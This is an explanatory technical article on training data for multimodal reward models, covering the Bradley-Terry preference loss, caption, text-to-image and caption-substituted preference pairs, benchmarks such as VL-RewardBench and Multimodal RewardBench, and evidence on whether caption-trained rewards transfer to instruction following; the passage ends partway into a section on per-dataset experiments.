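# Training data for multimodal reward models and how well they transfer to instruction following

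## What a multimodal reward model learns from

A multimodal reward model is a machine-learning model that rates answers to requests containing an image. It takes the image, the user's prompt and a candidate answer, and outputs a rating, usually a single number. The answers come from a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. Developers use the ratings to keep the best of several sampled answers, or as the training signal in reinforcement learning.

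People ask vision-language models to explain charts, read forms, solve geometry problems and write stories about paintings. Much of the public data for training multimodal reward models is narrower. It consists of comparisons between descriptions of photographs, often judged on whether they contain invented details, or between images generated from captions. A reward model trained on this data may or may not rank answers to other requests correctly, and understanding why it might fail requires knowing what the training signal consists of.

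### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three stages in training a vision-language model. Pre-training on captioned images connects the visual input to the language model. Instruction tuning on dialogues then teaches the model to understand questions and reply in the form requested. The reward model is used in the last stage, alignment with human preferences, which usually relies on comparisons between answers.

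The unit of comparison is the preference pair, which consists of an image, a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives an example that uses a photograph of a road junction. The prompt is a question about how many directions a car could take once the light turns green. The chosen answer is three, citing the arrow sign hanging between the signals, and the rejected answer is two.

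Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, a dataset of 120,000 human-labelled comparisons, set out the usual way to turn such pairs into a reward model. The developer takes a pretrained model and swaps the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs one number, the reward r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts two rewards into the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

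P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

The loss for the pair is −ln P, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the dataset. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the difference d is 1.5, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, P would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. If they were equal, P would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Each training step pushes d up with a strength proportional to 1 − P, so a badly misordered pair affects the model several times as much as a pair it already ranks correctly.

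The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss of 0.20. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) infers that training determines a reward only up to an added constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 0.8 on a question about a chart therefore doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as a score of 0.8 on a holiday photograph.

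The formula has no term for why the chosen answer is better, and this omission matters more for transfer than what the formula includes. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, such as accuracy, length, tone or the writer's identity. If the accurate answers in a dataset are also the long ones, a preference for length fits the labels about as well as a preference for accuracy, and the training pairs alone don't show which one the model has learned.

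*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three reward model designs trained on the same data. A scalar model outputs only a number, as described above; *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, an open model with seven billion parameters, is of this type. A critique-based model, the design used in MM-RLHF, first writes an assessment of the answer and then computes a score from both the answer and the assessment, so a poor critique makes the score less accurate. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the model's critiques with human annotations, accuracy on their own test rose from 85% to 93%. A generative model receives two answers at once and writes its verdict as text, sometimes after a long passage of reasoning. Any vision-language model can do this if prompted, and researchers then call it a judge. In *BaseReward*, no design was best on every test. On questions probing social bias,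 the scalar model scored 42.9% and a generative model with reasoning and further reinforcement learning scored 99.6%, while on one set of general prompts the scalar model led by 79.8% to 64.8%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suspect that the scalar model's weaknesses come more from missing training data than from its design.

### Three kinds of image-caption preferences

"Image-caption preference data" can mean three quite different things. Take a photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence.

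In description preferences, the answers being compared are descriptions of an image. For example, when the prompt asks for a description of a photograph, the chosen answer may mention a red fence and the rejected answer a blue one. Li, Fan and colleagues use this edit to illustrate their method, in which a program mass-produces pairs from web captions by changing only a colour, a number or a spatial word. Other datasets create rejected descriptions differently. In POVID, which targets hallucination (details in the answer that the image does not contain), they are correct descriptions with errors injected. All these pairs require the reward model to check text against an image, which is useful well beyond captioning. But because the request is always to describe the image, the pairs provide no information about whether an answer addressed the question.

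In text-to-image preference data, the prompt is a caption and the two candidates are generated pictures. If the caption is "two brown horses beside a red fence", one of the pictures might show three horses. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for such comparisons as the composition of objects, their spatial relations, whether each attribute sits on the right object, and how well the picture renders any text. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes a similar test set, MJ-Bench, whose dimensions include image quality and social bias. Some of this overlaps with judging written answers about images, because both tasks involve checking whether words match a picture. But text-to-image pairs contain no written answers, so a model trained only on them has seen no examples of a good explanation or a sound calculation.

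Caption-substituted preferences are preference pairs in which a caption replaces the image. For example, the caption might describe two brown horses and a red fence, with the prompt "How many animals are there?" and the answers "two" and "three". *RoVRM* (2024), which trained a visual reward model partly on text, had GPT-4o mini write detailed captions, but used existing human captions for photographs from COCO, a large captioned collection. The prompts can be as varied as those in the original dataset, but the data can't teach the model to interpret images, because the caption writer has already done that. If the question is about a word on a distant sign that the caption omits, the text contains no evidence for either answer.

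The term "instruction following" is also ambiguous. Yasunaga and colleagues use "visual instruction following" broadly, with "Write a fairy tale based on this painting" as their example. In a narrower sense, the term means obeying explicit constraints on format or content, such as a demand for exactly three sentences and no colour words. An accurate, well-written description in four sentences would satisfy most users in the broad sense but fail in the narrow one. Here, instruction following means doing what a user asks about an image, whatever the task, unless the narrow sense is specified.

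### Four parts of a data distribution

Since training minimises an average over pairs, the make-up of the dataset decides which mistakes are costly. Yu and colleagues break alignment datasets down into data sources, model responses and preference annotations. Dividing the sources further into images and prompts gives four parts, and these follow the order in which a pair comes into being:

P(image) × P(prompt | image) × P(two answers | image, prompt) × P(label | image, prompt, answers)

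The target distribution is the mix of images, prompts and answers on which the reward model will eventually work. Its users also have a standard by which they want answers judged. Training data can match the target on three of these four factors and still differ on the fourth.

According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, datasets such as VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF consist mostly of natural images and everyday dialogue, with few charts and little mathematics. For their own data, they grouped images into 100 clusters by visual similarity and sampled from each. The vision-language models they trained on this data still showed no significant gain on high-resolution benchmarks. They think this is probably because the data contained few very large images, a shortage that sampling by similarity does not correct.

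A balanced set of images can still come with mostly one type of question. The pool of image questions behind MM-RLHF, drawn from several public datasets, was 83.68% short-answer, 12.17% long-answer and 4.14% multiple-choice. To reduce this imbalance, Zhang, Yu and colleagues resampled toward a ratio of five short-answer to four long-answer to one multiple-choice question. They ended up with 12,063 short-answer, 9,575 long-answer and 2,125 multiple-choice image prompts, plus 4,235 prompts on video and 1,999 on safety. They kept prompts with near-identical wording because the same question has a different answer when asked of a different image.

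The models that generated the answers are the easiest part of the training data to overlook. Different models make different errors, and a reward model learns only from the errors in its training data. Hu and colleagues found that several reward models for generated images did poorly on the output of recent generators, and they suggest this may be because the training data came from systems of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era. Pairing matters too, since answers from the same model are harder to compare, and choosing among one model's samples requires exactly that comparison. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human raters on 79.7% of text-to-image pairs when the two images came from different generators, but on only 70.4% when they came from the same one.

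Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to captions that a vision-language model had written for the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing yields 50%. The human and machine captions differed in length and style as well as in accuracy, and the reward model evidently learned differences that often led it to prefer the worse response in the benchmark's pairs.

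Labels differ in their source and in the criterion used to judge answers. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) sorts the public datasets by source. People supplied the feedback for LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V, MM-RLHF and WildVision, and AI models supplied it for VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. The criterion varies independently of the source. RLAIF-V's labels concern faithfulness to the image, while annotators for MM-RLHF scored helpfulness, faithfulness and ethical considerations before giving an overall ranking. If one answer is terse and correct and another is fuller but contains an invented detail, a faithfulness label favours the first, while a helpfulness label may well favour the second. Two datasets with identical images, prompts and answers could therefore train opposite rewards. Most datasets leave the criterion implicit, but *Omni-Reward* (2025) writes it out and gives it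 to the reward model as part of the input.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare reward models by their accuracy on pairs with trusted labels. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names three primary benchmarks for this, and *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports results on the same three.

| Benchmark | Pairs available | Categories | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | hallucination 749, reasoning 317, general 181 | overall accuracy; macro average of the three categories |
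| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | visual question answering 1,200, reasoning 1,096, general preference 654, knowledge 630, general correctness 623, safety 508 | accuracy, overall and by category |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | multiple choice, long answers, short answers, safety, video | Acc (per pair); Acc+ (all pairs for a prompt correct) |

Random guessing scores 50% when there are two answers and no ties. The fewer the pairs, the further above 50% a score must be to distinguish it from chance. Near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points for 4,711 pairs, 2.8 for 1,247 and 7.5 for 170. The last figure is too low because many of those 170 pairs share a prompt.

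*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) collects hard cases. For the general and hallucination categories, it took pairs from existing preference datasets, used four small vision-language models as judges, and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. Human checkers then cut the remaining 3,785 pairs to 932. For the reasoning category, it paired commercial models' answers of nearly equal length to questions from two academic tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and people verified labels that GPT-4o had drafted. Because of the filtering, models can score below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, scored 28.3%, and a version with ten times the parameters scored 39.5%. On pairs sampled at random from the same sources, Gemini models exceeded 95%. VL-RewardBench scores therefore measure performance on cases that small models got wrong in 2024.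 They help compare models but give little information about error rates on ordinary requests.

Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set, so they strongly affect the overall score. The largest reward model that Li, Fan and colleagues trained on altered captions scored 81.0% on hallucination, 66.3% on reasoning and 47.5% on general prompts. Its overall score, weighted by the number of pairs, is 72.4%, ahead of GPT-4o's published 65.8%. Its macro average, which counts each category equally, is 64.9%. The macro average and especially the general score are more relevant to transfer from descriptions to instructions, though the general score is noisy because it covers 181 pairs.

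Some benchmark items also appear in training data, because the hallucination category draws on POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, which developers use to train models. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 items overlap with RLAIF-V. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those items, compared with 60 to 64% for models never trained on them. On the other 921 items, the fine-tuned models had no advantage.

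Multimodal RewardBench is broader and does not select for difficulty in the same way. For the general categories, Yasunaga and colleagues had three annotators compare answers from two different models. They separated pairs in which one answer is wrong from pairs in which both are right or both wrong and people prefer one. For knowledge and mathematics, they drew a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that style would reveal little about which was correct, and had experts check the reasoning behind the correct one. Of the 1,277 pairs in the general categories, 791 have prompts for long captions and 486 have other instructions, so a model trained on description preferences can get a respectable "general" score from tasks like those it was trained on. The original set had 5,211 pairs, but the release omits 500 items about hateful memes because of a restrictive licence. Scores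 on the two versions differ slightly (GPT-4o moves from 71.5% to 72.8%), so published scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same version.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a small random sample from the MM-RLHF data, so for a reward model trained on the rest of that dataset, it measures accuracy on data similar to its training data, not transfer. Its stricter measure, Acc+, gives credit for a prompt only if the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A random ordering would do this one time in six with three answers and one time in twenty-four with four. GPT-4o reached 74% on pairwise accuracy (Acc) and 50% on Acc+. The test set has about ten prompts per category, so a single prompt can move a category's Acc+ by about ten points.

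Newer benchmarks mostly extend the range of media. Omni-RewardBench, the test set from *Omni-Reward*, covers nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D. One variant allows ties, so guessing among the three options would score 33%. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that the answers in two earlier video benchmarks, which average 133 and 104 tokens, no longer resemble what reasoning models write, and it introduces a benchmark whose answers average 1,143 tokens.

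Multimodal RewardBench 2 (December 2025), the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, mixed sequences of text and images, and reasoning about images. Hu and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. The best judge in their tests, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 76.3%, compared with over 90% for people. Only the reasoning task is relevant to written answers to requests about images, and just 350 of its pairs have text alone on both sides. Most of the evidence on instruction following therefore still comes from the older sets.

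## Why preferences about captions say little about instructions

If every pair in a training set has the prompt "Describe this image", the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how the model scores descriptions. The model's scores for answers to any other request could take any values without changing the loss.

### What the loss leaves open

Let r(x, q, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt q about image x, and let q₀ be the description prompt. Take a trained reward r and add any function g that is zero whenever the prompt is q₀:

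r′(x, q, y) = r(x, q, y) + g(x, q, y), where g(x, q₀, y) = 0

The rewards r and r′ have the same loss on every training pair and the same accuracy on held-out descriptions, so an ordinary validation set gives no reason to prefer either. If g = −2r on all other prompts, r′ ranks descriptions exactly as r does but reverses r's ranking of all other answers. A real model is unlikely to do that, and more likely to learn a reward that measures whether the statements in an answer match the image, without using the prompt. On description data, such a reward does almost as well as one that uses the prompt, because a text that matches the image is usually a fair description of it.

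Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when the data fit equally well whatever its value. The reward on prompts that don't ask for descriptions is unidentified here, and a million more description pairs wouldn't change that. In practice, the reward on those prompts depends on the pretrained model and the training procedure. The pretrained model already interprets questions, and training changes its weights only to a limited extent. Architectures and optimisers also have an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit equally well. The resulting reward may work well for questions, but the preference data provide no check on whether it does.

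Most real datasets contain a few other prompts, but these only weaken the argument. Suppose 2% of the pairs are questions. If the model goes from ranking them confidently and correctly (a loss near 0) to giving both answers the same score (a loss of 0.69), the average loss over the dataset rises by only 0.014. Any change that lowers the loss on descriptions by 0.015 would more than offset that increase.

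*Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of text-only reward models, shows how much pretraining can affect a reward model's later judgments. Its 25 models performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Pairs of models agreed substantially less when their pretraining had started from different random seeds, so some of the divergence originated before any training on preference data. In that study, the data shifted because the answers came from a language model that had been trained against a reward. A shift in prompts is different, but the same reasoning applies.

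Li, Fan and colleagues trained multimodal reward models on web captions with small factual edits. They froze a vision-language model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the reward is w · h(x, q, y), where h is a list of numbers the frozen model computes from the image x, prompt q and answer y. The caption pairs determine the weights w, but h comes entirely from the pretrained model, even when the prompt is a question about a chart.

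In about two thirds of their pairs the original and edited captions were the same length, and in the rest the edited one was about 5% shorter, so the data contained very little information about whether longer answers are better. On the social-bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, where accuracy depended on answer length, the layer trained on a two-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the layer trained on an eight-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The correlation between reward and length had opposite signs in the two layers, even though both were trained with the same recipe on the same kind of data. Chance differences between runs don't explain this. When a shorter version of the training was repeated with eight seeds, the averages were 96.7% and 56.9%.

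Caption-substituted preferences largely escape this problem, because their prompts vary, and *RoVRM* found that they do help.

### A different standard of quality

Even if the reward transferred perfectly from captions to questions, it would still measure what the caption labels measured, which is often just faithfulness to the image. A person who asks a question wants an answer that is relevant, correct and complete. Calling a red bus blue fails both standards, but an answer can describe the image accurately and still be irrelevant or contain a calculation error.

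The difference is easy to work out from the scoring rule in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024). The paper's model estimates the probability p that each sentence contains a hallucination. A passage's score is the average of −ln(1 − p) over its sentences, which is the negative average log-probability of no hallucination, so lower is better.

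In this invented example, a user asks what colour a bus is, the bus is red, and the model has to choose among four answers. The values of p are also made up.

| Answer | p for each sentence | Average of −ln(1 − p) | Sum of −ln(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Five true sentences about the street, none giving the colour | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
| "Red", then four of those sentences | 0.05, then 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
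| "It is a bus" | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Averaging the risks ranks "Red" last, below five sentences that never mention the colour and below the same answer with padding. Summing them ranks "Red" above the five irrelevant sentences, because five small risks add up to more than one moderate risk. But "It is a bus" still ranks first, and an empty reply would rank above everything. Neither rule measures whether the user got an answer, and better estimates of p wouldn't change that.

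Truth alone is a poor standard even for descriptions. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) broke descriptions into their smallest self-contained statements and checked each one with vision-language models. They trained one reward model to prefer the description with the larger share of correct statements, and another to prefer the one with more statements. They then used these rewards to train LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with reinforcement learning, and tested the trained model on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a set of open-ended requests about images.

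The seven-billion-parameter version scored 65.3 before this training. Rewarding correctness alone raised its score to 67.3, rewarding quantity alone lowered it to 46.2, and rewarding both raised it to 76.0. The thirteen-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, scoring 72.8 before training, 74.3 with correctness alone, 56.9 with quantity alone and 78.3 with both. All the reinforcement learning was on captioning, so changing the reward criterion alone moved the smaller model's score by almost 30 points. The combined reward covers accuracy and completeness but not relevance, an omission that matters little when every request is for a detailed description.

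### Rewards trained to detect hallucinations

M-HalDetect, which Gunjal and colleagues built in 2023, is an early and clear example of training data made up only of image descriptions. Invented detail was a much more basic problem then, and about 30% of the text that InstructBLIP, the model they studied, wrote about images was hallucinated. They asked InstructBLIP to describe 4,000 COCO images and sampled four answers for each, for 16,000 descriptions in all. Every prompt came from a pool of instructions for describing an image, though the paper calls the results visual question answering examples.

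Ten annotators marked parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. Analysis meant interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life. Gunjal and colleagues used these marks to label whole sentences, counting a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was marked inaccurate or unsure. They replaced InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier and trained it to predict each sentence's label at the end of the sentence. The identification argument applies to this classification loss as it does to a Bradley-Terry loss, because every training example is a description.

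Their first classifier had two classes, and they counted analysis as accurate. It gave low scores to hallucinations, as intended, but very high scores to subjective commentary. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that harmless commentary is easier to recognise than a correct factual statement. Choosing answers by this score would have favoured descriptions with more commentary and fewer facts, much as the invented scores above favour sentences that don't answer the question. They then made analysis a separate class. The three-class model had a lower raw accuracy on sentences (71.4% against 79.2%), but it did about as well as the two-class model when they merged its accurate and analysis classes, and they used it from then on.

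The remedy works for descriptions, where commentary is mostly padding, but answering a question such as why people are queueing outside a shop requires interpretation. Although the annotators marked implausible analysis as inaccurate, their labels don't separate plausible analysis that explains something from plausible analysis that doesn't.

As a way to select descriptions, the model worked well. Human raters judged 71% of the content in InstructBLIP's ordinary output to be truthful. When the reward model picked the best of 64 samples, the figure was 87%, and when it picked the worst of 64 it was 53%. Selection also helped with two models that had contributed nothing to the training data. With the best of 16 samples, LLaVA went from 80.5% to 83.4% and mPLUG-OWL from 47.6% to 70.7%. (The paper's abstract gives a 57% cut in hallucination for mPLUG-OWL, but these figures imply about 44%.)

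This is real transfer, but only to the same kind of text from new sources. The human evaluation used 50 fresh COCO images and reused the dataset's own description prompts. It measured the share of inaccurate words, excluding analysis. Gunjal and colleagues did not test the reward model on answers to questions, documents, calculations or any other instruction. They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic, and perhaps less precise, after training, as one would expect from a standard that penalises errors and gives no credit for detail. A developer also cannot assume that one hallucination dataset can replace another, since Ye and colleagues found that reward models trained on one often did badly on the rest.

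In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) automated the labelling, then trained a vision-language model with the rewards. ChatGPT split each description into simple facts about objects, their attributes and their relations, and LLaVA-1.5 checked those facts against the image. Jing and Du used 3,500 images to train three reward models, one for each kind of fact. They trained both the reward models and the vision-language model with only one prompt, "Describe this image in detail."

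The trained model nonetheless got better at answering questions. On MMHal-Bench, 96 image questions designed to provoke hallucinations, it scored 3.09, compared with 1.76 for a version without the reinforcement learning, and its hallucination rate was 36% instead of 67%. On POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture, its F1 score was 83.4, compared with 81.0 for the version without reinforcement learning and 66.4 for the original LLaVA model. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 2.4 points of the 17-point gain over LLaVA.

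Ye and colleagues saw something similar with a stronger model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. After reinforcement learning on captions alone, its score rose from 90.7 to 100.5 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and from 57.5 to 59.3 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. Its scores hardly changed on benchmarks of charts, diagrams and university-level problems, going from 80.0 to 80.3 on ChartQA, from 81.4 to 81.3 on AI2D and from 48.8 to 47.9 on MMMU.

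These results are evidence that preferences about descriptions can be useful for other tasks, but the vision-language model did the generalising. A model that learns to mention only what it can see when it describes a picture may do the same when it answers questions, because the same weights produce both. The reward models in this training only had to score descriptions, the kind of text they had learned from. A developer who wants to score answers to questions directly, whether for best-of-n or for reinforcement learning on mixed prompts, needs the reward model itself to generalise, and neither study's gains show that it would.

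### Preferences between generated images

Text-to-image preferences are further removed from instructions, because the choice is between two pictures. A developer has to convert them before using them in a reward model for written answers. *Omni-Reward* swaps the roles of text and image, so the caption becomes the answer and the model scores it once against each picture.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss compares two answers about one image. The converted loss compares the rewards of one caption, t, paired with the chosen picture I_c and with the rejected picture I_r. Here σ stands for the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in rewards into a probability:

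L = −mean[ ln σ( r(I_c, t) − r(I_r, t) ) ]

The caption t is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so training never compares two answers. To see what this costs, imagine that the reward for a text about an image is a sum of three parts:

r(I, t) = a(I) + b(t) + m(I, t)

Here a is the quality of the image, b is the quality of the text alone, and m is how well they match. A real network doesn't separate these terms so neatly, but the simplification helps show what each kind of pair trains. An ordinary pair has the same image on both sides, so a cancels and training shapes b and m, while a converted pair has the same text on both sides, so b cancels and training shapes a and m. When the finished model ranks several answers about one image, a has no effect, but b may decide the ranking because it includes whether a sum is right or an explanation is coherent. The conversion therefore uses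 part of the training signal on a, which doesn't affect the ranking, and leaves b where it started.

How much a reward model learns about whether a picture matches its caption depends on why people preferred one picture to the other. If they often chose the prettier one, the model can reduce its loss considerably without checking the caption. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested existing reward models trained on human preferences and found none that was strong at both predicting those preferences and reasoning about what a picture shows. One of them, HPSv3, still fell short in visual reasoning despite using a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 million pairs.

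*DT2IT-MRM*, published in April 2026, put the *Omni-Reward* conversion to a direct test against an alternative. The alternative shows the model both pictures at once, together with the caption and an instruction to evaluate them. The two candidate answers are sentences such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and its opposite. With e for the evaluation instruction, and y_c and y_r for the right and wrong sentences, the loss is:

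L = −mean[ ln σ( r(X, y_c) − r(X, y_r) ) ], where X = (I_c, I_r, t, e) or (I_r, I_c, t, e)

This is the ordinary loss again, with one input and two competing answers. Anything that depends on the pictures alone now cancels. Shuffling the order of the pictures makes each sentence right equally often, so the wording alone doesn't predict the label either. The model can reduce its loss only by relating the sentence to the pictures.

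The experiment used 50,000 text-to-image preferences from two public datasets, EvalMuse and HPDv2, and a reward model was trained on each version. A separate comparison in the same work used 50,000 pairs of answers to questions and instructions about single images, including charts, documents, geometry problems and safety prompts.

| 50,000 training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
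|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, one caption scored against each picture | 46.0 | 55.0 | 47.6 |
| Text-to-image, a judgement between two pictures | 56.5 | 65.0 | 59.4 |
| Answers to questions and instructions | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |

With the caption held constant, the model scored slightly above chance on one benchmark, below chance on another, and indistinguishably from chance on the small MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Asking for a judgement between two pictures raised the score by 10 to 12 points on each benchmark. The human preferences came from the same sample in both cases, so the improvement comes from the conversion.

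The model was still 13 to 19 points behind the one trained on questions and instructions. Neither the number of pairs nor the form of the loss, which is the same in the last two rows, can explain this gap, but everything else about the data differs. The reformulated pairs compare two answers, but those answers are always stock verdicts on two pictures, so the model never trains on wrong calculations, incomplete replies or misread labels. The preference labels may also account for part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 scored the question-and-instruction pairs using a reference answer, which is probably a cleaner signal than people's taste in pictures. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

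When *DT2IT-MRM* added 133,000 of the reformulated pairs to 337,000 question-and-instruction pairs, overall accuracy across the three benchmarks rose from 78.7% to 79.4%.

An experiment in *Omni-Reward* suggests the same conclusion. It trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that handles text, images and audio, on different parts of the paper's data and tested each version on several tasks. The figures below exclude ties.

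| Training data | Written answers about images | Text-only answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model acts as a judge) | 66.1 | 74.0 | 58.5 |
| Text-only preferences | 67.2 | 85.3 | 51.5 |
| Written answers about images | 73.7 | 85.8 | 47.6 |
| Generated images and videos | 55.4 | 59.8 | 67.8 |

Training on generated images and videos made the model better at judging generated images but about 11 points worse than the untrained model at judging written answers about images. Its score for judging text-only answers fell by 14 points, as one would expect if the loss no longer depended on the quality of the text. Training on written answers also lowered the score for generated images, from 58.5% to below chance.

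Comparisons with the untrained model need some care because it wrote a critique and then a verdict, whereas the trained versions produced a number from a newly added layer. A new layer cannot at first distinguish the better of two texts, and these pairs give it little chance to learn. The low score may therefore be due as much to the new layer not learning to use the model's knowledge as to training destroying that knowledge. The practical result for someone choosing training data is the same in either case, since text-only preferences prepared the model better for judging answers about images than image-generation preferences did.

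PickScore and HPSv2, two older scorers built specifically for generated images, show the same pattern. They reached 69.6% and 73.7% on generated images in the *Omni-Reward* benchmark, but only 53.5% and 55.1% on written answers about images.

### Training on descriptions alone and testing on instructions

The most direct evidence on description preferences comes from Li and colleagues, whose linear layers learned from edited captions and nothing else. They compared each layer with the frozen model's own judgement, taking the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability. Since they had used Multimodal RewardBench to choose which internal layer of the model to read, VL-RewardBench is the fairer test. These are its scores before and after the caption training, in per cent:

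| Frozen model | General requests | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.5 → 42.5 | 59.8 → 76.2 | 52.7 → 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.4 → 42.0 | 52.2 → 77.4 | 56.8 → 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.9 → 42.5 | 55.4 → 76.5 | 56.1 → 63.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 42.5 → 34.8 | 61.6 → 67.8 | 54.6 → 56.8 |

Scores on hallucination, the category most like the training data, rose by 16 to 25 points for the Qwen models, and scores on reasoning rose by 4 to 7. Every model got worse on general requests. The margin of error in this small category is about 7 points, so most of the individual drops could be noise. The four rows also share the same test pairs, so they aren't independent evidence. These results don't establish that caption training harms judgement on general requests, but they show no sign that it helps, even in the models where it helped a great deal with hallucination.

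Caption training slightly weakened two models' ability to judge visual question answering on Multimodal RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 89.2% before caption training and 85.5% after it, while GLM-4.1V-9B went from 89.2% to 85.7%. In both cases, the ability came from pretraining. The caption-trained layers still scored between 85% and 91%, and without the earlier scores for comparison, a developer would easily credit the preference data for these results.

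Training on the edited captions raised the 4B model's accuracy on mathematics from 58.2% to 71.6%, which is some evidence of transfer. The choice of internal layer may have inflated this figure, but 13 points is a large gain, and reasoning on VL-RewardBench also improved, though by less. A possible explanation is that the pretrained model represents different kinds of error in partly similar ways, so a layer trained to detect a wrong colour also detects some wrong steps in a calculation. If so, description preferences can help with other tasks when the pretrained model already represents the errors in those tasks similarly.

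The choice of training captions also matters. Li and colleagues trained two layers on separate quarters of their edited captions, each of which contained a small factual error. They chose the quarters by how much the edit changed the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The layers scored almost the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, however, one scored 72.0% for hallucination and 63.4% for reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have missed this difference.

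This experiment on description data is controlled but narrow. A linear layer on a frozen model can only reweight the features the model already has, whereas ordinary reward model training changes the whole network and could strengthen or weaken the connections between tasks. The pairs were captions with mechanical edits, so they lacked the mixture of omissions, vagueness and subtle mistakes found in pairs of real descriptions. The experiment also had no matching dataset with the same images and varied prompts. The evidence is still indirect for a fully trained reward model that has learned from people's preferences between real descriptions. A direct test would use the same images, answer-writing models and labellers to build two datasets of equal size, one of descriptions and one of mixed requests, then train a reward model on each and test both models on both kinds of prompt.

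## Testing whether a reward model transfers

Accuracy on pairs held out at random from the training data can't show whether a reward model transfers. Li, Fan and colleagues trained 540 versions of their caption-based reward model with different learning rates and other settings. All 540 ranked at least 99.5% of held-out caption pairs correctly, and choosing among them by benchmark score changed that score by only 0.03 points. In another run, the rejected answer was always the caption of a different image. The model learned to rank 99% of such pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

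### Designing the test

A transfer test needs a deliberate difference between the training data and the test data. The simplest way to create one is to keep an entire dataset out of training and test on it. Separate datasets may contain the same photographs, so the developer also has to search for duplicates. Li, Fan and colleagues reduced every image to a 256-bit fingerprint, treated two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most 10 bits, and searched separately for identical prompts. Their caption data shared five images with Multimodal RewardBench and none with VL-RewardBench.

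Holding out a task is a stricter test. For example, to find out whether a reward model can judge answers about charts without having trained on any, the developer removes every chart question from the training data, whatever its source, and tests the model only on charts. The developer then compares it with a second model trained on the same number of pairs, with the chart questions left in.

A developer can compare datasets by training one model on each, using the same pretrained model, settings and number of pairs. The developer then tests every model on every dataset. Researchers have done this cross-testing with VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. The developer should report each model's accuracy by category, next to the pretrained model's score before preference training.

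Subtracting a model's score on unfamiliar data from its score on familiar data gives a raw transfer gap, but some test sets are simply harder than others. A reference model R, trained on different data, helps to correct for this. If A is accuracy, the corrected gap for model X is:

[A(X, familiar) − A(R, familiar)] − [A(X, unfamiliar) − A(R, unfamiliar)]

Some common benchmarks may share sources with a reward model's training data, which makes them weaker tests of transfer. VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench both draw on public preference datasets. For example, VL-RewardBench uses VLFeedback and WildVision for its general category. Multimodal RewardBench has newly collected answers and labels, so it is the best of the three for testing transfer from those datasets.

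### Training on one dataset at a time

In September 2025, Zhang, Yang and colleagues published the broadest experiment of this kind in *BaseReward*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on each of five multimodal and six text-only preference datasets.

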